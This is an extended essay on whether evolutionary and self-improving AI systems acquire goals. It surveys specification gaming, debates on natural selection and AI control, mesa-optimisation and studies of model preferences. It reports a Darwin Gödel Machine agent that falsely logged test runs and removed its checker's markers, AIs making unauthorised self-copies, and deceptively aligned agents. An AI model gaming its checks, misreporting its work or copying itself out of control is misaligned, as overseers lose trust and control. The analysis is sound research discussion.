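A fitness function can also reward something its designer didn't want. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories about surprises in digital evolution, which applies variation and selection to programs or simulated creatures. Many of the stories date from the 1990s and 2000s.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and wanted them to learn to move across the ground. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and gained brief speed by falling over, rather than developing legs or crawling like snakes. Some added a somersault. Sims stopped this by letting each creature fall and settle before he measured its speed.

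Another case is even closer to the example of the engineer. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a sorting program with a bug to GenProg, which repairs software through variation and selection. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every program a perfect score.

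In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, although a real landing would have been a disaster.

Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with mutations, and he wanted to keep their copying speed from rising. His system measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs vary in the same way as the normal ones. This helped, but some programs now performed the tasks that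 sped up their copying only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

Lehman and colleagues chose the most interesting of 90 submissions, so these stories don't show how often such things happen. The researchers do suspect that the most common kind of surprise in the field is a mismatch between what people mean to select and what they actually select. Even a single case shows that the fitness function and the designer's purpose are different things. Sims wanted to evolve walking or crawling, but his formula measured speed, which the creatures achieved by falling.

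The critic can reply that we call the falling creatures a failure only because of what Sims wanted. This is true, and his purpose also led him to change the scoring. But during a run, his purpose had an effect only through the formula he had already written. So "improvement" can mean that the score rose or that the program became more useful to someone, and the loop needs a designer's purpose only for the second kind.

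Score-gaming still happens in loops that use language models. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, some agents wrote logs falsely indicating that they had run tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this by scoring agents with a check that looked for certain markers in their records. One agent removed the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The check then found no false claims and gave the agent a perfect score, even though it had not solved the problem.

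Designers can make such gaming harder by hiding the score from the agents, as Weco reportedly did in AIDE², because an agent then has less chance to study the test and write code to suit it. But the programs in the older experiments didn't see their scores either, and selection can favour a program that exploits a flaw in a test even if the program has no access to its score.

### Does gaming show that a program wants something?

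Selection can produce a program that deletes the answer files even if the program doesn't want a good score, unlike a student who steals exam answers, who clearly wants a good mark. This can happen as long as random edits reach the flaw in the scoring more easily than the intended solution.

Suppose that repairing a sorting program takes three particular edits at once, each with a probability of one in 1,000, while making it return an empty list takes only one such edit. A batch of 1,000 variants then has a 63% chance of containing a program that returns an empty list, and about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a real repair. Suppose also that programs that return an empty list pass all ten tests, while all others pass five. If one program in 1,000 returns an empty list at the start, selection with perfect copying will raise that share to about half the population in ten rounds, even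 though no program has compared the two solutions or chosen the easier one.

Ofria's system deleted fast mutants that kept copying themselves during the test and spared those that stopped. The survivors passed on this response to the test inputs. Behaving differently during the test makes them seem more cunning, but they didn't have to know that the inputs came from a test or that anyone was trying to remove fast copiers. Harris's theorem about deception likewise depends on what evaluators reward, not on what programs intend.

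We could test whether a program wants a high score by fixing the flaw and seeing what the same program does next. The program that returns an empty list would keep returning an empty list, even if the corrected tests gave it a score of zero. The loop might later produce a program that exploits another flaw, but that would be a different program. If a single program noticed the change, looked for another flaw and exploited it, we would have more reason to think it was pursuing the score.

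The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to judge. Selection could have kept it because of its perfect score, but a language model wrote the edit that removed the markers. The model may have been looking for any way to raise the score, or it may have attempted the task clumsily or repeated a pattern from the code it was trained on. We could learn more by giving the model the same job many times and changing which shortcuts were available.

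### Evolution without a fitness function

If the loop gets all its direction from a designer's goal, removing the fitness function should leave the programs with no direction. Researchers have tried removing it in several ways.

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer full of programs that copy themselves. He wrote the first self-copying program, the "ancestor", by hand. Its descendants mutated, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how they competed for processor time and memory. Ray didn't score them. Programs that copied themselves more often became more common, and those that failed to copy themselves disappeared. Some became parasites that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. The ancestor had 80 instructions, while one of these parasites had only 45.

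Novelty search removes the target but keeps a rule for selection. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed it, scored each candidate by how much its behaviour differed from that of earlier candidates. For a simulated robot in a maze, the score might be the average distance between the place where it stopped and the k nearest places where other robots had stopped:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

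If k is 3 and these distances are 2, 4 and 6 metres, the robot's novelty is 4. Its distance from the exit does not affect its score.

In 2011, Lehman and Stanley reported an experiment on a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for getting near the exit, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that reached it, because the robots tended to get stuck in the dead ends. When they rewarded novelty, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. The fitness function no longer described what they hoped to find, but they still designed it, chose to compare robots by where they stopped, and ended a run when one reached the exit. So novelty search shows that a designer's target can be unnecessary or even get in the way, but not that a loop can do without a designed fitness function.

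The experiments in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) had no fitness function and no self-copying program to start from. They began with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had only ten instructions, so most bytes did nothing. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte string, ran it for a limited number of steps, and split it in two again. Because a program's code and data were stored in the same place, a running program could overwrite itself or its partner.

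At first, these interactions mostly shuffled bytes around. But in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. If S is a program that copies itself and F is any other program, the essential step is

S + F → S + S

The self-copying program writes its own code over its partner's. Both copies can then do the same to other partners, so such a program can spread quickly without a fitness score. In one example, the program copied itself backwards, but the copy still worked because its instructions read the same in both directions.

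Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) later developed a direct test for self-copying in *BFF*, which let them distinguish a self-copying program's first appearance from its takeover of the soup. They then compared the soup with simple random sampling.

| How new programs arose | Programs tested, on average, before a self-copying one appeared |
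|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful byte value favoured | 94,000 |

Once the researchers made instructions more common, random sampling produced a self-copying program much faster than the soup did. So luck can account for the first such program, but the program can't spread unless it interacts with others. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build on pieces that earlier programs had copied, self-copying programs still appeared but no longer took over.

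In all these experiments, people made important choices about the language, the length of the programs and how the programs met. The choice of language may have been crucial, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copying programs in a very simple language called SUBLEQ. But these choices work differently from a fitness function. A breeder who dislikes a trait can stop selecting for it, whereas nothing in Tierra would have held parasites back if Ray had hoped they would not appear.

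### Does better copying count as improvement?

When a random string of bytes turns into a self-copying program, it gains an ability that nobody asked for. We can't call the change an improvement just because some measure went up, because some measure usually does. The programs might contain more copies of the letter Q, for example.

Copying ability is a less arbitrary choice, because it explains why some programs replaced others. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tracked how this ability changed in a soup that began with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The first self-copying programs to spread used nearly all of their bytes to copy themselves two bytes at a time. Later, programs that copied themselves whole with a single instruction took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying and were more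 likely to work after a mutation.

Most of these runs also included mathematical tasks. A program that solved its task was more likely to interact with another program, though it still had to copy itself without help. The more compact kind took over sooner with the tasks, but it also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the reward for solving them. Copying therefore became more robust even though no fitness function favoured robustness.

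In the runs with tasks, the number of tasks solved fell while the first kind of self-copying program was spreading, because its copying instructions left no room for anything else. The number rose again after the compact kind took over. A designer who only wants solutions has little reason to let copying evolve. The system solved more of the harder tasks when Cicala and colleagues built copying into it.

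These soups are also relevant to step 3 of the argument for self-improvement without wanting, which is that the program from one round can run the next. A self-copying program makes its own successors, and competition for space determines which ones survive. The improvement is narrow, since the programs only get better at making more of themselves. But no person or formula ranks them, so the objection that the loop's goal comes from a designer doesn't apply to this improvement.

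### Designed and evolved utility functions

Telmo Menezes (2016) argues that only evolution can keep an advanced system going for long. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, he considers an AI whose designers gave it a utility function. If the AI can change its own code and is much more intelligent than its designers, he expects it to get past any protection they put around that function. It can then replace the function with one that is trivial to satisfy, after which it stops because it has no reason to do anything else.

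Menezes thinks evolution eliminates systems that give up on everything, because they leave no descendants. Only systems that kept going remain. He concludes that any utility function we find in an evolutionary process comes down to persistence. This function describes which systems remain, and nobody designs it or stores it in the system.

Omohundro's argument implies the opposite for the designed AI, since a system that judges every change by its present goal would reject an easier goal. Menezes's argument applies better to a system whose only goal is a high number, like Omohundro's chess robot that increases its own win counter. It is unclear which kind of system people will build, so Menezes's claim that designed AIs must eventually stop seems too strong.

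His account of evolved systems is more plausible, but "utility function" may be a misleading name for persistence. The self-copying programs in a soup spread because of what their instructions did, without calculating how to persist or ranking outcomes by persistence. We could say they have the goal of persisting in the loose sense that rivers have the goal of reaching the sea.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

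If unsupervised selection favours whatever persists, it could favour AI systems that protect themselves and compete with people. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) made this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
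3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences.

Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three requirements for natural selection. There are many AI systems, some do better than others in the market, and developers copy features of the successful ones. In nature, selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves under particular conditions, such as when animals help their relatives or can expect a favour in return. He thought these conditions were unlikely to hold between people and AIs that surpass them in every way, so competition between companies would tend to favour selfish AIs.

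In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" of evolving populations. A population can be more or less Darwinian depending on, for example, how faithfully its members copy themselves, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Bacteria evolving drug resistance are a clear case, while most computer viruses are a marginal one because they spread at different rates but rarely mutate.

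Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also far from the clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Engineers predict which changes will help, make large changes at once, and take ideas from competitors, so lines of descent are not neatly separate. By this standard, AutoML-Zero, which makes random edits, is more Darwinian than the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model plans the changes.

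Above all, people decide which AIs to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select docile animals. Survival of the fittest doesn't favour aggression if the breeder removes the aggressive animals. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that it could be very dangerous if highly capable AIs escaped human control and reproduced on their own, which they call "going feral".

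Score-gaming weakens the comparison with domestication. Breeders select for what they can observe, and Ofria's system spared fast copiers because they appeared not to copy at all. A company that wants honest AIs but tests them badly might likewise keep those that only appear honest. This still differs from Hendrycks's prediction, because an AI can do well on a flawed test without trying to protect itself.

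### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and people lose control. In ecosystems, they write, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

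Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* accepts part of the case for domestication, agreeing that evolving AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe if people keep control of it as breeders do. But it says breeding AIs is riskier than breeding animals. Developers select for cognitive ability, which could make an AI harder to control, whereas farmers select for traits like better milk, which don't make a cow harder to control. Anyone can also copy and change a freely available model, so companies that select for docility may have little influence over what other people select for later.

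They also don't think that planned changes make AI evolution any safer. An AI could work out which abilities it needed to survive and then find code that provides them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing makes the process less Darwinian. But borrowing could also make the process faster, so being less Darwinian doesn't necessarily make it less dangerous.

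In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than human players without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one narrow domain doesn't bring a desire for power, but it is less reassuring about agents that can write and run code. He also argues that it is still breeding when many users select AIs for different purposes, even if some of those purposes are harmful. Farmers in many places bred many kinds of dogs and crops without a central plan.

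The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a technique that brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, and that no agent reproduces outside the researchers' control. He seems right about this system as it stands.

In July 2026, the *Proceedings* published a short version of Boudry's criticisms, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), whose paper he had criticised, responded in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They concede that these abilities did not come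 from evolution and that AI may be only at the first steps towards uncontrolled evolution, but they worry that self-copying makes the later steps possible.

Boudry also concedes, in *What Does AI Want?*, that developers will probably have to select AIs by their outward behaviour and that this carries some risk, but he adds that animal breeders did the same for thousands of years. He had already written that AIs will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects a long contest between feral AIs and the people and AIs that hunt them, not the end of humanity. Both sides of the debate want to ban the release of self-copying AI agents.

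Much of the remaining dispute is about deception. Boudry thinks that AI companies select against it, because they retrain models that deceive people. He also argues that today's language models only appear to deceive, since whether a particular lie succeeds doesn't affect how they are copied in future. But companies can't retrain a model to stop deceiving people unless they notice the deception. If misleading answers improve a model's test results, and its developers then build the next version from it, its success at misleading people affects what they copy. As in Ofria's experiment, this could happen without any intention to deceive.

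According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the original paper recommends absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry objects to the paper's appeal to the precautionary principle, because delaying a useful technology can also do harm. His example is opposition to nuclear power, which he blames for many deaths from air pollution.

Regulators would also need to know when a breeder scenario is turning into an ecosystem. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds and a test of how easily a whole system could evolve, including the software around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine would probably count as a breeder scenario today. That could change if its agents earned money, rented their own servers and copied themselves whenever they could afford to, even if the researchers kept the original fitness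 function.

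## Can a process without desires produce programs that have them?

Natural selection has no desires, but it produced animals that have them. Wolves that sought out food and mates left more offspring than wolves that didn't, so the desires behind this behaviour spread too. Breeders later made dogs calmer and more eager to please, but they started with animals that already had desires.

An improvement loop with no desires may still produce programs that have them. Both sides of the debate about AI goals accept this precedent, but they disagree about whether the way people train and select AI systems is likely to have the same result.

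### How selection can preserve a motive

Two programs that behave the same way in every test get the same score, whatever happens inside them. If one of them behaves well because of an inner goal, selection preserves the goal along with the behaviour.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of how this could happen in AI. They distinguish what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised for holding water because its designer looks for a shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself doesn't optimise anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. This includes a program that compares thousands of delivery routes, but not one that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring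 numbers.

By this definition, the improvement loop is an optimiser too, since it searches through programs using a stored fitness function. It may produce a program that is also an optimiser, because searching is often a good way to do a task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and call its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results during training, rather than one that someone wrote.

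Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things will get the same score. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the second agent may skilfully make its way to the box.

At least four kinds of program could get full marks in the original mazes.

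| What guides the program | What it does in a maze with a blue door and a red box |
|---|---|
| Fixed habits, without any search | Hard to predict |
| The goal of reaching doors | Goes to the door |
| The goal of reaching red things | Goes to the box |
| Some other goal that a high score would serve | Goes to the door for as long as this serves its goal |

Hubinger and colleagues call the last kind deceptively aligned. It would have to understand what its trainers reward and see an advantage in providing it, so it needs much more foresight than the others.

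Selection doesn't favor any of these programs while their scores are equal, so how common each one becomes depends on how often the variation operator produces it. But the testers can make the scores differ by giving one maze in ten a blue door. Suppose the agents that seek doors now score 10 and those that seek red things score 9. If the two kinds start out equally common, the door-seekers will make up 89% of the population after 20 rounds of perfect copying. Testers can select against a wrong goal this way, but only if they think of a situation in which it lowers the score.

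Hubinger and colleagues mainly have in mind gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Gradient descent doesn't need a population of variants, but the errors still measure only what the network does. It also matters for improvement loops that rely on language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a model that a company had already trained, so any goals the model had acquired in training would have entered the loop with the first agent.

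Human beings are the standard example of a mismatch. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people care about other things, and some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur, but they warn that it would not hold up under close scrutiny. They also point out that plants evolved without trying to achieve anything, and in 2019 they considered the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers very poorly understood. So the mechanism explains how selection could give a program a goal, but not how often it does.

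### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

The AI researcher Nate Soares expects goals to appear in any AI that can complete long and difficult tasks. He uses "want" in a behavioural sense, close to what philosophers call persistence and plasticity. In this sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A large engineering project, for example, may take years, and nobody can plan for every late delivery or failed test. An AI that switched to a new goal after each setback would never finish. Soares therefore thinks that being able to do such tasks is more or less the same thing as having wants of this kind.

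He also claims, with less argument, that the AI has to pursue some target persistently, though not necessarily the one its trainers had in mind.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat both claims in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's just by having good intuitions about drugs, but they think a cure for ageing would require a dogged and strategic system that worked out what it needed to learn and ran its own experiments. They say companies will push their AIs to become more "driven" as they try to solve harder problems. They see an early sign of this in OpenAI's o1 model, which behaved in a driven way during a computer security exercise, although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general and not to hack. They don't think such an AI needs feelings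 of determination, since the chess computer Deep Blue played without any passion for the game.

The argument for the second claim relies on human evolution. Natural selection could have given people a single drive to have descendants, so that they looked for food only for that purpose. Instead, people have a separate desire for hot meals. Such desires served reproduction well enough for a very long time, and it became obvious that they differed from a desire for descendants only when people were clever enough to invent birth control.

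Some evidence supports the first claim. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that abilities such as persistence and adaptability might underlie success at long tasks, and describes simple tests of them. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Soares would predict this result. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation could come from general ability. A model can also adapt well to obstacles without having a target of its own.

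Suppose an engineer asks a language model for the next step in building a bridge, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. When the steel is late, the model suggests another supplier. They get the bridge built despite many setbacks, but the model doesn't have to retain the goal, because the engineer includes it in each question. If the engineer asked about a tunnel the next day, the model would help with that just as well.

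A short program could replace the engineer and keep submitting the same question. The whole system would then want the bridge in Soares's sense, but someone could make it want a tunnel by editing one line. Similarly, replacing an improvement loop's fitness function immediately redirects the loop. This kind of wanting poses little threat to the people who control the question.

The danger Yudkowsky and Soares worry about therefore depends on their second claim, that an AI will hold on to a target its makers didn't choose. Persistence may move into the model itself, since asking for instructions at every step is slow and companies want models that can work alone for hours. But training on many different tasks works against a fixed goal. A model that always tried to build bridges would fail at translation and tax returns. A model could do well at every task only if it pursued whatever goal was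 in the prompt, or if its own goal gave it a reason to do well at everything people asked.

### What do AI developers select for?

Drexler thinks comparisons with evolution have misled people. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, he describes a common expectation that any intelligent system will have its own goals, protect itself and resist control. He calls this the "creature frame". It seems natural because every intelligent being we have met descends from organisms that had to stay alive. An animal's abilities, including its intelligence, exist because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce or came with other traits that did.

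AI developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of these requires a system to preserve itself. A company can switch off a model, store the file and start it again a year later, whereas an animal that stopped functioning for a year would be dead.

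Drexler therefore expects AI to have "responsive agency" by default, which means it applies its intelligence to a task when somebody asks, and the task can include pursuing a goal. But a system trained to win a game gets its reward for winning, so it has no reason to want to play often, or at all.

He makes a similar point about AI that automates AI research. Such systems help to design networks, generate training data and test other systems, while people and programs create, modify and discard the models involved. No single entity continues through the process and could want to improve itself. This is a good objection to Omohundro's picture of one agent rewriting its own code to serve its goal. But a goal can persist without one lasting individual. Animals have passed hunger on to their offspring for many millions of years. If one model writes training data for the next, some of its tendencies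 could likewise pass to its successor.

Drexler's argument also applies better to survival than to other goals. An agent that learned to seek red things never needed to stay alive. It acquired that goal because it produced good results on the task, and Drexler agrees that developers select for task performance. AI development could therefore produce few survival instincts but many odd goals related to tasks.

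An AI with an odd goal could have an instrumental reason to protect itself. Drexler accepts this argument for systems that act on final goals, but he objects when people apply it to every intelligent system. A model can work out how someone might take over a company without itself attempting the takeover.

Drexler also describes several ways AI could come to act on goals. Developers might build systems that maintain their goals, or use reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with its surroundings for a long time. Language models also learn from a great deal of writing by and about people who want to live, gain power and carry out long-term plans, and can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts it. He expects learned patterns to be easier to change than the drives that evolution built whole organisms around. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

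Since critics often take him to be saying more than he does, Drexler lists four things that he does not claim:

- that AI systems cannot show goal-directed behaviour
- that arguments for instrumental convergence are wrong, given their conditions
- that AI development poses no risks
- that capable AI systems are automatically safe

He worries most that developers will select systems for pleasing people. Social media companies selected algorithms for keeping users engaged, and he blames those algorithms for addiction and polarisation, although they produced the engagement their designers measured.

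Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mostly on those who say dangerous goals are inevitable. They would have to show that such goals appear in every sufficiently capable AI, while he needs only one kind of design that stays under control. He suggests dividing large tasks as organisations do, with some systems drawing up plans, people choosing between the plans, and other systems carrying out limited parts of the work. This is a fair reply to the claim that danger is unavoidable, but a safe design helps only if companies use it. One can predict that companies will build persistent agents because customers will pay for them, without making any claim about every possible AI.

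### Can a machine that follows instructions want anything?

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a simpler reason to doubt that AI has desires. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he describes a computer as a device without wants that follows simple instructions, uses its memory and produces output. That output can be extremely complex, and no general method can determine from a program's code what it will do. Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training, not to independent agency.

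He is right that complexity alone isn't evidence of desire. A weather simulation can be hard to predict, and nobody thinks it has desires. But his argument seems to rule out human desires too. One of his readers asked whether brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, a system can follow simple rules at one level and still want things at another. Behaviour that comes from training can also involve desire, just as a dog's taste for meat comes from evolution and the dog still wants the meat.

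Fortnow could reply that brains have something that computers lack, such as consciousness or a body that they have to keep alive. Some theories of desire require one of these. But that would be a different argument, and it wouldn't depend on computers following instructions.

### Which disagreements are about the word "want"?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to get planning permission for a wind farm. The council rejects the application three times, and each time the agent finds out why and submits a better one. Soares would say the agent wants the permission. Fortnow would say it is following instructions, and Drexler could call it responsive agency. All three could have predicted this behaviour, so here they disagree only about what to call it.

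If the company cancels the project, an agent with only the goal in its instructions should stop, but one that had acquired a lasting goal of its own might try to keep the project going. Drexler thinks people can build very capable systems that stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs good enough at overcoming obstacles will pursue targets nobody gave them. This disagreement is about facts, so redefining "want" wouldn't resolve it. We could learn something about it by cancelling many projects and watching what the agents did next.

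The two sides also make different predictions about what an agent would do without instructions and about whether companies can solve the hardest problems without long-running agents. Neither side's predictions depend on whether the agent feels disappointed when the council says no.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have anything like lasting wants. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. There were 500 outcomes in all, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers also reversed the order of each pair, in case a model simply favoured the first option. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability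 of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ]

Φ is the area under a standard bell curve up to the given value. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Preferences are incoherent if they form a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random answers would produce a circle in 25% of sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

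Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strong preferences had reversed. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But the models only compared descriptions of possible futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that the models actively resist change.

Some researchers have concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. However, a coherent ranking of options isn't enough for a desire. A printed list of the hundred best films is consistent but has no desires. We also need to know whether the ranking extends to new choices and affects what the model does.

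Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models on new choices. Someone who prefers a week by the sea to a new coat should still prefer the week by the sea if the hotel improves. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes from the earlier experiment and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, repeating each comparison 20 times. A model should have chosen the better versions of an outcome at least as often as the worse ones.

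On average, this held all the way up in only 59.5% of cases. Individual models ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%, and bigger models did not always do better.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models usually understood which version was better, picking it 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly. But the test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of going wrong, a one-in-twelve chance would produce the average result. The models did tend to choose better outcomes more often. The experiment therefore suggests that models have rough preferences, but not the exact and stable ranking that a single utility function would give. *Jointly Modeling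 Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that choices also vary with the order of the options, how the task is presented and the role the model is playing.

Both earlier experiments relied on what models said about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter one if the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), as Mazeika and colleagues also found.

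Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are hard to explain by what developers reward, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work. If so, training has produced lasting tendencies that nobody selected for. The researchers also let models write about anything, devised questions that would lead to similar writing, and found that models almost always preferred these questions to ones people had asked. The researchers compare this to a taste for leisure, but it may show only that models tend to choose the kind of text they were already likely to produce.

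### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

People usually put more effort into a competition when they want the prize. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They first worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as adopting a policy or saving lives in a particular country. The rankings predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy, which supports the earlier finding of coherence.

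Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor would fund. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

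| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting entry |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better work when given encouraging prompts, so they were capable of it, but they didn't do better work for the outcomes they ranked highly. These results are evidence against treating the rankings as desires, at least on the action theory, which ties desires to dispositions to act.

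These results aren't decisive. The models may not have believed any sponsor existed, and saving lives in a low-ranked country may still have been worth some effort. The models also did worse work when winning would cause harm, so the promised consequences did sometimes affect their work. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and that training may influence behaviour more than a ranking of imaginary outcomes does.

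Researchers can also look for preferences inside a model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks two models would choose. Artificially strengthening this pattern while a model was reading about a task had a large effect on which task it then completed. The pattern is closer to a desire than a list of films is, because it helps to cause the choice. But the value it gave a task depended on the role the model was playing. Harmful tasks normally got a low value, but they got a high one when the model played an evil character. If this is a desire, it may belong to the character more than to the model.

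### How fully do models pursue a goal they are given?

A model that fails at a task may lack ability, or it may not be trying hard enough. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by making full use of their abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

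In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, but the measurements contained errors. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose the model would average 17 centimetres if it measured as well as it could, but it actually averages 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then 0.75, because it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres over random choice.

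Everitt and colleagues tested each model's ability to measure in a separate task. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling them to "really go for it" helped only a little. But the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable feature of a model.

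This result counts against treating ability and behavioural wanting as the same thing, since a model could have an ability and not use it. Soares could reply that his claim is about long tasks and these were short. Most of the models date from 2024, and even the newest are far behind today's best. The experiment also covers only goals that the researchers put in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may give a model other goals, such as keeping its answers short, which could compete with measuring carefully.

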